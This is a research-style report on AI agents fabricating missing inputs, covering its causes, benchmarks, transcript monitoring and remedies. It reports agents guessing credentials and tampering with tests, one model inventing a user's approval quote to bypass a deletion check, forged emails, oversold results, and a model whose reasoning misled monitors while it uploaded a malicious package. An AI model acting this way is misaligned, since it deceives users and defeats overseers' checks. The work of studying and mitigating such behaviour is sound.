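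Other cases are hard to place. The Venmo account belongs in the first row if nobody had told the agent the real name, and in the second if somebody had. Deloitte's wrong titles could belong in either row, depending on whether the source list its staff gave the chatbot was complete. Too little is public about Replit's 4,000 fictional people or the visa applications to place them.

Asking would have helped most with the inputs in the first row. In the last row, an honest answer would have been that there was nothing to find, and the agent would have had to give up part of its task.

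### Typical values and mandatory fields

A model learns to predict text, and maria.lopez@example.org is a good prediction whether or not the mailbox exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training leads statistically to some errors, because a model that cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts will produce some incorrect ones. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but it cannot tell from a charity director's name whether her email address contains a full stop.

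This explains the content of the inventions well, including the Simpsons' address and the two colleagues called Sarah, but it explains less well why an agent doesn't stop when it is guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper about how people judge the reliability of language models, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, so it has some usable information about which of its answers are guesses.

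The same paper describes a more pessimistic argument by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. They count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", so their proof does not show that an agent must make up an address when it could ask for one.

Mandatory fields add pressure to invent details, as the email tool example showed. Developers can make this worse by combining conflicting rules. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a study of agents with unreliable tools, uses a prompt that forbids the model to invent missing arguments such as amounts, dates and ZIP codes, and a setting that forces it to call a particular tool. These rules conflict only when a required value is missing. The model then cannot make a valid call without inventing the value, and the setting prevents it from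 replying with a question. The prompt offers a fallback for invalid calls, in which the model returns data in a fixed format, but that format has no place for a question either.

Mandatory fields explain the outreach emails and perhaps the footnotes, but not the Venmo account, which the shop's agent gave in an ordinary chat message, or Ash's report on the phone. In the last two cases, the model could have said that it did not know.

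### What does training reward?

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student facing a hard exam. If a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a blank one, the student should always guess. They argue that hallucination persists because most tests of AI models use this scoring and developers optimise models to do well on them.

A simple formula extends the argument to agents, whose mistakes may go unnoticed. Suppose that:

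- *p* is the chance that an invented value is right
- *d* is the chance that somebody catches a wrong one
- *c* is the penalty for a wrong value that somebody catches
- *a* is the credit for asking

A right value earns one point. So does a wrong value that nobody catches, because the task looks finished. Inventing then pays better than asking when

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*dc* > *a*

Take a guess with a 5% chance of being right, a penalty of one point and no credit for asking. The left side becomes 1 − 1.9*d*, so inventing pays until the chance of detection reaches about 0.53. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real training run, but changing them shows what matters:

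| Penalty (*c*) | Credit for asking (*a*) | Inventing pays while *d* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit: it always pays |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.11 |

If a grader gives no penalty for wrong guesses and no credit for asking, inventing a detail scores higher on average than asking, even if the grader catches every mistake, because a guess is occasionally right. Giving half a point for asking has the same effect here as deducting one point for a wrong guess.

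Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever produced it. If inventing a detail scores well, an agent can learn to do it without working out why. The score also leaves out harm to people outside the exercise, such as a detective who reads a false tip.

Which of two models scores higher on a test can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, compares OpenAI's results for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. If only correct answers count, the older model scores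 two points higher. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

People who rate a model's answers can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Companies use such ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers automatically and learns the raters' preference. A plausible invention can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. Bohacek explained Ash's behaviour in much the same way.

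The most direct evidence that training can reward guessing comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. During training, the model practised using software through a screen, mouse and keyboard. A small fraction of the tasks began at a login page without giving the model the login details. The model could not complete these tasks by reporting that the details were missing, but it could sometimes log in by typing "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic found that these tasks encouraged models to guess common credentials and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys.

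Anthropic then tested several Claude models on other tasks that had a login page but provided no login details. In every run, every model tried to guess the login details or get around the login page. Mythos 5.1 also took more serious steps, such as tampering with the test's software, in about 20% of runs.

This does not prove that the faulty tasks caused the guessing. Anthropic would need to compare these models with one trained without such tasks, and a model might try "admin" because so many manuals mention it. Unlike an email form, a login page rejects a wrong guess at once, so *d* is 1 in the formula, but trying is still worthwhile if a failed attempt has no penalty. The outreach agents had an even stronger incentive by their own count, because they treated every email that did not bounce as delivered.

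### Does it help to have somebody to ask?

Some agents had nobody to ask. The agent that wrote the police tip was running in an automated test with no user to answer questions, and the AI Village's staff mostly left their agents alone. But an agent can report a problem without getting an answer. *Drift-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that receive faulty instructions, gives them separate actions for asking about a missing value and for reporting an obstacle. Ratliff's agents could have written "no user tests yet" in Slack even if nobody was online to read it.

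Agents also fail to ask even when somebody is available to answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and gave them a tool for asking a person. With complete information, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had the tool but had to decide when to use it, they solved 4% to 24%. They solved almost none without the tool, which confirms that the missing information mattered.

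This large drop cannot come from a lack of skill, because the same models could do the work once they had the facts. Giving agents a way to ask questions is not enough. Coding agents such as Claude Code already have one, and the researchers found that these agents rarely use it at the right time.

An agent can also ask too much. The researchers point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, so they also score agents on Ask-F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were useful with the share of the gaps it asked about. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks about three of them, with one question each, scores 0.86. If it also asks seven irrelevant questions, it scores 0.43.

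How a user words a request can affect whether an agent asks questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review an action first, mostly to confirm what they were about to do, and in 16% of cases where the user simply asked them to act. An instruction to finish a task may therefore discourage questions even if it does not forbid them.

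A request can also imply that the missing input is there, so the agent has to contradict the user to answer truthfully. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it noticed hallucinations "especially when a simulated user appeared to expect some missing input" to be visible. For example, a user might ask what the attached contract says about cancellation when there is no attachment. Petersson's request for the latest monthly safety inspection report and the request for o3 to look up a list of 93 people had the same form.

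If the label marking a detail as invented is lost, an agent can go on treating the detail as real, as happened with o3's placeholders and Kyle's career. This does not explain why the agent invented the detail in the first place, but it makes the agent less likely to ask for the real one later, because nothing appears to be missing.

### Tests that remove an input on purpose

The cause of a single incident is hard to infer, but researchers can remove an input, repeat the test many times and count how often a model makes something up.

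OpenAI deleted the images from prompts that asked about them. According to Hetzscholdt, its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

Anthropic ran a broader test for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. It used two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asked for something that needed a tool, such as running a command or querying a database, but no such tool was connected. In the other, the prompt contained an unfilled placeholder, mentioned a missing attachment, or referred to an earlier conversation that had never happened.

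*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's charts, gives the share of honest responses. The equivalent rates of invention are:

| Model | Missing tool | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Best earlier Claude model in the comparison | 38.2% (Haiku 4.5) | 19.2% (Sonnet 4.6) |

Opus 4.6 invented something in 74% of the missing-tool prompts, but Anthropic had selected those prompts because Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. Haiku and Sonnet are better points of comparison, though the selection may have affected their results too.

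Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and a result, as though a command had run. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

The gap is fairly easy to notice in these prompts because the image or attachment is missing from the start, and the model has little to do except reply to the user. An agent in the middle of a long task has more ways to continue.

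### The email that was not there

Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 is closer to the incidents. The company altered simulated computers so that the intended solution to each task was impossible, then checked whether the model asked for help or worked around the problem on its own. In one task, the model had to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email itself, using hallucinated information, and sent it.

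People expect a forwarded message to contain someone else's words, so the recipient would have taken the invented email for a real one. In another task, the model had to label an issue in a code repository that did not exist. It created the repository, added an issue and labelled it. Unlike the invented email, the repository now existed, but creating it hid the missing input just as effectively.

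Anthropic also tried using the system prompt to discourage the models from being overeager, but Opus 4.6 still worked around the obstacles. Anthropic found that the later Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to do this by default, but that changing the system prompt easily reduced the behavior. The published rates combine every kind of workaround, so they do not show how often either model forged an email.

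Other researchers withhold values that a tool needs and score the agent's response, but they differ on what counts as a failure. *UniACE* (2026) lets an agent ask for a missing value, use a reasonable default or correctly infer it from context, and gives zero for any hallucinated value. In the weather example, Fahrenheit might pass as a reasonable default, but New York would not.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has graders check whether a value could have come from the user, an earlier tool result, a policy or simple arithmetic before they call it fabricated. An agent could therefore subtract four readable receipts from a card statement to find the fifth. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from skipping clarification to obtaining every withheld value and using it correctly. The lowest score covers both agents that guess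 and agents that fail without asking, so a low average could come from invented values or from harmless failures.

### How do the newest models do?

The newest models have improved more at noticing a missing attachment than at asking about an unclear task. *PersonaCUABench*, published in October 2026, gave models information-finding tasks without stating everything the simulated user wanted. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%.

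The models also asked mostly about the wrong things. Of their 609 questions across the whole study, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

These low rates show that even the best models available still rarely ask. But the agents did not necessarily invent a specific value each time they didn't ask. An agent that is not told how many hotels to list might reasonably list five.

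Asking also didn't reliably improve the results. When attempts at the same task were compared, four models scored better on those where they asked a question, and five scored worse. One reason may be that the simulated users are themselves language models. In 78% of their answers they added details that were not in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. Attempts with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

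Models can ask good questions when the gap is obvious. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes the goal or other content from a task and checks whether the agent asks for it. In one run, a GPT model had to filter bank transactions but did not know whose. It asked which company to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. Answers to those questions would have removed any need to invent details.

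Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models invent details less often. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results or earlier messages significantly less than previous models. Anthropic also checked how often a model's final report contradicted what the model had done during training. On tasks given to both models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The check flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

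Most training tasks can be completed, so an overall rate below 1% is compatible with a much higher rate on tasks where something is missing. Hetzscholdt mentions an external test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the situations its simulated sessions are likely to miss. To find out how often its agent will invent an address, a company needs to test it on people whose addresses the agent cannot find.

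### Deception or error?

Deceiving someone normally means telling them something you know is false or unsupported so that they will believe it. To call an invented detail deceptive, we would need some evidence that the model had registered that the information was missing, and some reason to think it wrote the detail in order to be believed.

According to Hetzscholdt's essay, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce "bullshit" rather than lies or hallucinations. They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Critics have replied that the label is misleading or a category mistake. Hetzscholdt still thinks it suits a model that summarises a document it never received, because such a model has no belief about the document and so cannot be lying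 about it.

That argument overlooks the summary's implied claim that the model has read an attachment. The model's own input contains evidence of whether it has. GPT-5 recognised that images were missing in most of the cases where o3 had described them, so the prompts must have contained enough information to tell. o3 may have failed to use that information, which would be an error, or it may have recognised that the images were missing and answered anyway.

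A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which of these happened. gpt-oss-20b wrote that it had no names and should not fabricate any, then made up a pricing team for Petersson. Presenting invented people as real after noting the gap is deception in the everyday sense, although the harm was slight. Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6's training likewise found confident answers where the model's private reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number" of confident answers that the model was unsure about.

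In a more troubling case, an agent invented a user's permission. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 was working inside the company and tried to delete a job to free computing power for an experiment. A check would have blocked the deletion without the user's explicit approval, so the model satisfied it by inventing a quotation from the user: "Bypass limit for deletes please".

Anthropic's account mentions an approval message from the user, so even here the model may have distorted a real message into a broader one rather than inventing it from nothing. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and describes them as aimed at completing the user's task.

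Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 takes a similar view of that model. It uses the phrase "locally deceptive behavior" for cases such as falsifying the results of failed tools, but concludes that the model's overeager behaviour is well explained by the simple goal of completing its tasks, without any hidden long-term aim. These judgments are compatible because a model can deceive someone to finish a task without having a larger plan, just as an employee might make up an expense to complete a form without plotting against the company.

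Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that written reasoning can show only part of how a model reasons. The company has little confidence that any leading model fully explains its reasoning, and cites studies in which models left out important, unflattering information.

For most of the incidents, the error view is still better supported. No published reasoning shows the shop's agent, Replit's agent or the police tip's author noticing a gap and deciding to hide it. The outreach emails are a mixed case. The guessed addresses look like errors, since a false address could only prevent the agents from reaching anyone. The invented testimonials and engagement numbers are harder to explain as errors, because they were useful only if the recipients believed them.

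## How were the inventions discovered, and how late?

People recognised some inventions within minutes and others only after weeks or months. The delay depended mostly on whether the detail reached somebody who already knew the truth. Ratliff knew that nobody had tested his company's app, so he recognised Ash's progress report as false during the phone call. The Philadelphia police could not tell that their anonymous witness did not exist, and learned this from Anthropic 81 days after the tip arrived.

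| Case | Date of invention | Date of discovery | Delay | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office shop's Venmo account | Spring 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Sarah" at Andon Labs | 31 March 2025 | Probably the same day | Probably hours | An Andon Labs employee |
| The AI Village's list of 93 people | May or June 2025 | By 13 June 2025 | Unknown | Several people, including Sage's Adam Binksmith |
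| Deloitte's Newfoundland references | By May 2025 | By November 2025 | Up to about six months from publication | The Independent |
| Deloitte's Australian references | Shortly before 4 July 2025 | By 22 August 2025 | About seven weeks at most | Christopher Rudge, an academic |
| Replit's fictional people | July 2025 | Probably by 17 July 2025 | Probably a week at most | Jason Lemkin, the user |
| Ash's progress report | 2025, day unknown | During the same call | Minutes | Evan Ratliff, the user |
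| KPMG's references and case studies | By October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | GPTZero |
| Addresses for the charity emails | From 28 October 2025 | By 26 December 2025 | 59 days at most | Sage, the operator |
| The Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic, the operator |

Some of the inventions may have been discovered earlier than the dates given here. For example, 22 August is when a newspaper first asked about Deloitte's Australian report, but Rudge may have noticed the errors before then. The 72-day figure for the tip relies partly on Anthropic's account, because the September date in the police statement quoted by ABC News came from the company.

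An average of these delays would be misleading, because the table contains only inventions that somebody found. If people found half of all inventions within a week and never found the other half, a table like this would show an average delay of less than a week.

### What gave the inventions away

Sometimes a computer rejects an invented value before anyone suspects it, as when an email bounces or a payment app finds no such user. The rejection can come within seconds, but the check tests only whether the value is in use, so an invented detail that belongs to a stranger passes.

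A rejection also has to reach a person who understands it before it can expose an invention. The AI Village's agents got their first bounced emails on the day they began writing to charities, and responded by writing to more charities. In Philadelphia, the spam filter may have delayed the discovery by keeping the tip from detectives.

Users found inventions by looking at what the agent had produced, as Lemkin did with his app. This works best when users know roughly what to expect. A user who had never looked at the original contact list might have mistaken a page of fictional executives for real contacts.

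An invention about a real person or organisation can be discovered if it reaches them or someone who knows their work. Rudge, who knew the cited researchers' work, spotted Deloitte's fake titles, and UBS and three other organisations disputed KPMG's claims about them. But the Village's agents made their false claim, that Heifer International was using the agents' web tool, to other charities, which had no particular reason to check with Heifer.

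GPTZero looked up each of KPMG's references, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown. Neither company needed to know the truth in advance. Their methods can find an invention that nobody has complained about, and software can do much of the work.

### How automated citation checking works

A typical citation checker handles each reference in four steps:

1. It splits the reference into its parts, such as the author, title, journal, year and pages.
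2. It searches catalogues, journal indexes and the web for the work.
3. It compares each part with the closest match it has found.
4. It marks the reference as accurate, altered or untraceable, and a person looks up the doubtful ones.

The third step is difficult because the software has to decide how close a match must be. Deloitte cited a nonexistent book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, which shares five of its seven words with the title of a real book by the same author. It also cited a real article by Carney, "Automation and conditionality", under a wrong nine-word title that shares only the word "and" with the correct one. A checker that compared only titles would rate the nonexistent book as a better match than the real article. A checker that also used the journal, year and issue could identify Carney's article, but the citation for the nonexistent book also named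 a real author and publisher.

The KPMG case gives only a rough idea of how accurate such checking is. The four organisations' complaints matched GPTZero's verdicts, but four matches do not show how many bad references a checker would miss. Measuring that would require testing it on a mix of references already known to be real or invented.

Even a perfect search for the cited works would show only whether they exist. Some of KPMG's sources were real but did not support the claims they were cited for. A checker can catch this only by opening the source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it.

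Catalogues also do not list interviews and internal files, which Deloitte cited often in its Australian review, so a failed search for an interview does not show whether it took place. A citation checker also cannot check a figure that has no reference, such as the 40% improvement that Ash reported.

### How a model reviews transcripts

An operator may have far too many transcripts for people to check for inventions, but it can have a language model read them instead. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the AI oversight lab Transluce did this with 8,600 real coding agent sessions.

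Transluce looked for agents weakening the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and for "overselling success", which meant suggesting that work was more complete or better checked than the transcript indicated. For each behaviour, Transluce gave a Claude model a short description and some annotated transcripts. The model turned these into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, and the team reviewed and corrected the rubric by hand. A language model acting as a judge then applied the rubric to each transcript and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe.

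The judge found severe overselling in about 86 of 4,788 sessions (1.8%) from the public dataset SWE-chat. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, although it had deleted a test it failed to convert.

The same method could be used to check for invented details. Under the rubric, the judge would look for the source of every address, name and figure the agent used. If maria.lopez@example.org appears in the agent's email but not on any web page or in any message before it, the agent probably made it up.

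This would not catch an invention the agent had copied from its notes, such as Kyle's Stanford degree, unless the judge also read the transcript of the call in which Kyle first claimed it.

When inventions are rare, most flagged transcripts can be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain an invented detail. A judge finds 16 of them, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980, or about 100. Only about 14% of the 116 flagged transcripts then contain an invention. Zhang reports that Transluce particularly tried to avoid false positives among severe cases. A stricter rubric leaves people fewer transcripts to read, but it usually misses more real cases.

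An agent's reasoning can also mislead the people and monitors judging its actions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the PyPI registry while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as one with nothing real at stake. In July, Anthropic itself had attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's word for this.

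Hiding an agent's reasoning from the model that judges its transcript might help. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding text, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. But the reasoning can contain the best evidence against an agent. The agent that deleted the test had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before it announced success. An operator could have a model judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the transcripts where the verdicts differ.

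### Was Anthropic's September scan looking for cases like the tip?

Anthropic designed its largest known search of its transcripts to find break-ins, not false statements on web forms. The company reported the search on 9 September 2026, 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip.

Anthropic started with a smaller search in July, when it had an AI agent look through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That search led to three of the four incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

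Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had them. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

If the tip's transcript was among the 481 million, the first stage should have flagged it, since the agent's whole task was to visit web pages. Whether it was included is unclear, because Anthropic included "many" of its other tests but not necessarily all.

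The second stage was less suited to finding the tip. In the four incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access and then attacked real systems. The agent in Philadelphia was supposed to be online, and it used a public form in the ordinary way. A reviewer could see the problem only by asking whether the agent had any basis for its sighting.

Claude could even have read the transcript, noticed the false sighting and still left it out of the results. In October, Anthropic described the tip and its other new cases as "significantly less severe" than the cybersecurity incidents. The September result therefore doesn't rule out many smaller inventions in the transcripts, and it doesn't show that Claude rarely makes up what it types into a form.

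### Which inventions stay out of the public record

Outsiders mostly hear about an invention when it fails visibly or embarrasses a well-known organisation. Lemkin had complained about fake data by 17 July 2025, but Cybernews' article first appeared on 21 July, according to its update log, four days after the agent deleted the database. The press might never have reported on the fictional people without the deletion.

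The invented references in Deloitte's Australian report became public because a government department put the report online, where Rudge could read it. If a private company had commissioned the same review, only its own staff might have seen the footnotes, and the company would have had little reason to disclose that the report cited books that did not exist.

Of these inventions, a plausible figure in a private spreadsheet is the least likely to be discovered. Because Wang and colleagues were recording an agent's work for a study, they saw it make up expenses. In an ordinary office, the manager might have filed the spreadsheet without noticing, and the case would have gone unreported.

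Reported cases can be a poor guide to which inventions are common, because some are easier to discover than others. Suppose that agents invent 100 email addresses and 1,000 expense figures in a month. People discover 80 of the addresses when emails bounce, but happen to notice only 10 of the figures. Invented addresses would then seem eight times as common as invented figures, although the agents had invented ten times as many figures.

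The documented cases also come disproportionately from operators that publish their mistakes. Anthropic and Sage appear often partly because they describe what their agents did. An operator that never searches its transcripts, or doesn't publish what it finds, will seem to have better-behaved agents.

### What the incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database groups published reports under numbered incidents, so that a widely covered case counts only once. The public can submit new reports. The Replit entry, number 1152, contains five reports, including the one from Cybernews. Much of the coverage relied on Lemkin, so the five reports should not be treated as five independent confirmations. The database does not cover inventions that nobody has published anything about.

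The OECD's monitor also works from news articles. It labels each case an incident or a hazard. The Replit case is labeled an incident because, according to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the agent harmed property and business operations. The entry classifies the harm as economic and reputational and has no separate label for fabricated data, so anyone counting invented records would have to read the descriptions instead of adding up the categories. A false figure that a user corrected before it caused harm would not meet the same test for an incident.

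METR's catalogue depends less on the press. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR found the other 24 by searching public documents with an AI agent. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. That difference depends partly on how much each company publishes, so it doesn't mean that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models.

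The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Because METR counts only deliberate conduct, it would probably also exclude the Venmo account and the guessed email addresses. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated on its tests, and included only the most interesting ones after a quick review.

METR's findings support reading transcripts. In 5 of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

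None of the three collections can show how often agents invent details, because they list only some of the failures. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of tasks in which an agent could have invented something, which is known in controlled tests.

Transluce's review also covered a known number of sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Zhang warns against using the study to compare models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

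A company can estimate how often its own agents invent values by picking finished work at random and tracing every value to its source. If it checks 300 expense spreadsheets this way and finds no invented figures, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its agents' spreadsheets contain one.

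## What was changed afterwards, and did it help?

Most changes operators made after these incidents limited the damage an invented detail could do, but didn't make the agents less likely to invent one. The best evidence that invention can be reduced comes from experiments. In one, adding a short instruction cut false answers after failed lookups from about 14% to under 1%.

### New tools and procedures in the office shop

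Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 for the second phase of Project Vend, which it described in December 2025. It also gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for checking prices and delivery times, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

The new payment-link tool probably did the most to stop the agent from inventing another account, because a customer who receives a link does not need an account name. But Anthropic said it added the tool so the agent could collect money before ordering goods, in case a customer never paid.

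A required check addressed invented figures more directly. In the first phase, the agent had answered product requests with a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions were to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes but gives no figures for it. The model, tools and instructions also changed over the same period, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

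Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shop agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shop agent and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots.

That makes it a poor check on invented facts. After one overnight conversation, Seymour Cash said the business had an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and the shop's agent congratulated it. Even a sober-looking update got the remaining revenue gap wrong. With a target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20, it gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

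The shop's agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, when staff had only been voting on a name for Seymour Cash. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

### What Replit, the AI Village and Anthropic restricted

Replit's changes mainly protect real records. Fortune reported that within days of the deletion, Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback and a planning-only mode, which was still in development. Separate databases would not have stopped the agent from making up 4,000 people, but would have given it a proper place to keep test data. If the agent had written the people into a page's code instead, they would have reached the live app with the next release. In planning mode, an agent cannot change the app, but it can still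 falsely tell the user that a test has passed. Lemkin told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" even if he had known more about AI.

The AI Village's rule against unsolicited email is meant to stop agents from bothering strangers. Agents that obey it will send fewer emails overall, and therefore fewer to invented addresses. But the rule does not tell them to find addresses in real sources or to leave out made-up testimonials. If a teacher wrote in to ask about the puzzle game, an agent could still make up a claim that many teachers were using it. Binksmith said the agents were "switching their approach completely", in a statement that Willison reproduces, but this was an impression from the day of the change, not a count of later emails.

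Anthropic responded more drastically to the police tip. In October 2026 it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. This prevents an agent from sending a false tip to the police, but the agent can still write the same tip into a copy of the page. Anthropic set no date for restoring access and does not appear to have announced its return.

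Anthropic's earlier safeguards would probably have missed the tip. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a program that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia agent used a public form in the ordinary way, so the program would have had little to flag.

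The same post describes a change that may address a cause of invention more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them. If a model learns to guess from tasks that it cannot complete honestly, repairing those tasks should help, but Anthropic does not report an effect on invented details. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

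Rewarding honesty directly can also go wrong. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating. Among other things, the model kept adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

### A payment account that the model never writes

A developer can take some details out of the model's hands altogether. Suppose an office shop sells a box of tea for $12 as order 118, and the customer asks on Slack how to pay. If the model writes the reply, it has to supply an account name and may make one up. The developer can avoid this as follows:

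1. Staff enter the real account, @office-tea, in a settings file that the model cannot edit.
2. The developer gives the model a payment tool with one field, the order number. The tool has no field for an account or an amount.
3. When the customer asks how to pay, the model calls the tool with the number 118.
4. The software looks up the order. If it finds none, it returns an error and sends nothing.
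5. If it finds the order, the software writes to the customer itself: "Please pay $12.00 to @office-tea for order 118."

This design fixes the account and requires a lookup to succeed before anything goes out. A developer could do the same for outreach emails by making the agent choose a recipient from a checked contact list instead of typing an address.

It can still go wrong in several ways. The model can type a different account name in an ordinary chat message, unless the developer removes its access to chat or blocks messages containing other accounts. It can also pick order 117 and send the customer somebody else's bill with the right account on it. If staff mistype the account in the settings file, every customer receives the same wrong name, although a single test payment would expose the mistake.

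The larger limit is that storing values only works when somebody has a correct value to store. A shop can keep its account name in a settings file, but the Philadelphia agent had nothing to look up because the witness did not exist.

Checking only the form of a tool call is a weaker safeguard. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that rejects calls to tools that do not exist and calls whose arguments do not fit the tool's definition. An invented email address would still pass, just as it passes an email tool's format check.

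### Giving the agent a way to report failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for facts such as a bank balance, and rigged every call to return nothing usable. They then added an instruction to start each answer with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED".

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused tool faults in 2,100 runs by four models. They tried two changes separately. One was a plain instruction not to make up values. The other was a monitor that combined a stronger model, which supervised the agent after an error, with code that compared the final answer with what the tools had returned.

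| Remedy | Study | False answers without it | False answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required "OK" or "FAILED" line | Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| An instruction to check the result, with no "FAILED" option | Sethi and colleagues | 14.10% | 6.54% |
| An instruction not to make up values | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| A monitor with code checks | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 10.8% |

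The two studies count false answers differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Both counts also include answers that are not considered invented here, such as a garbled value that the tool returned and the model repeated.

The "FAILED" line worked far better than an instruction to check, apparently because it gave the model something acceptable to write instead of an answer. But every lookup in that experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The experiment did not measure how often the line would make an agent withhold a correct value.

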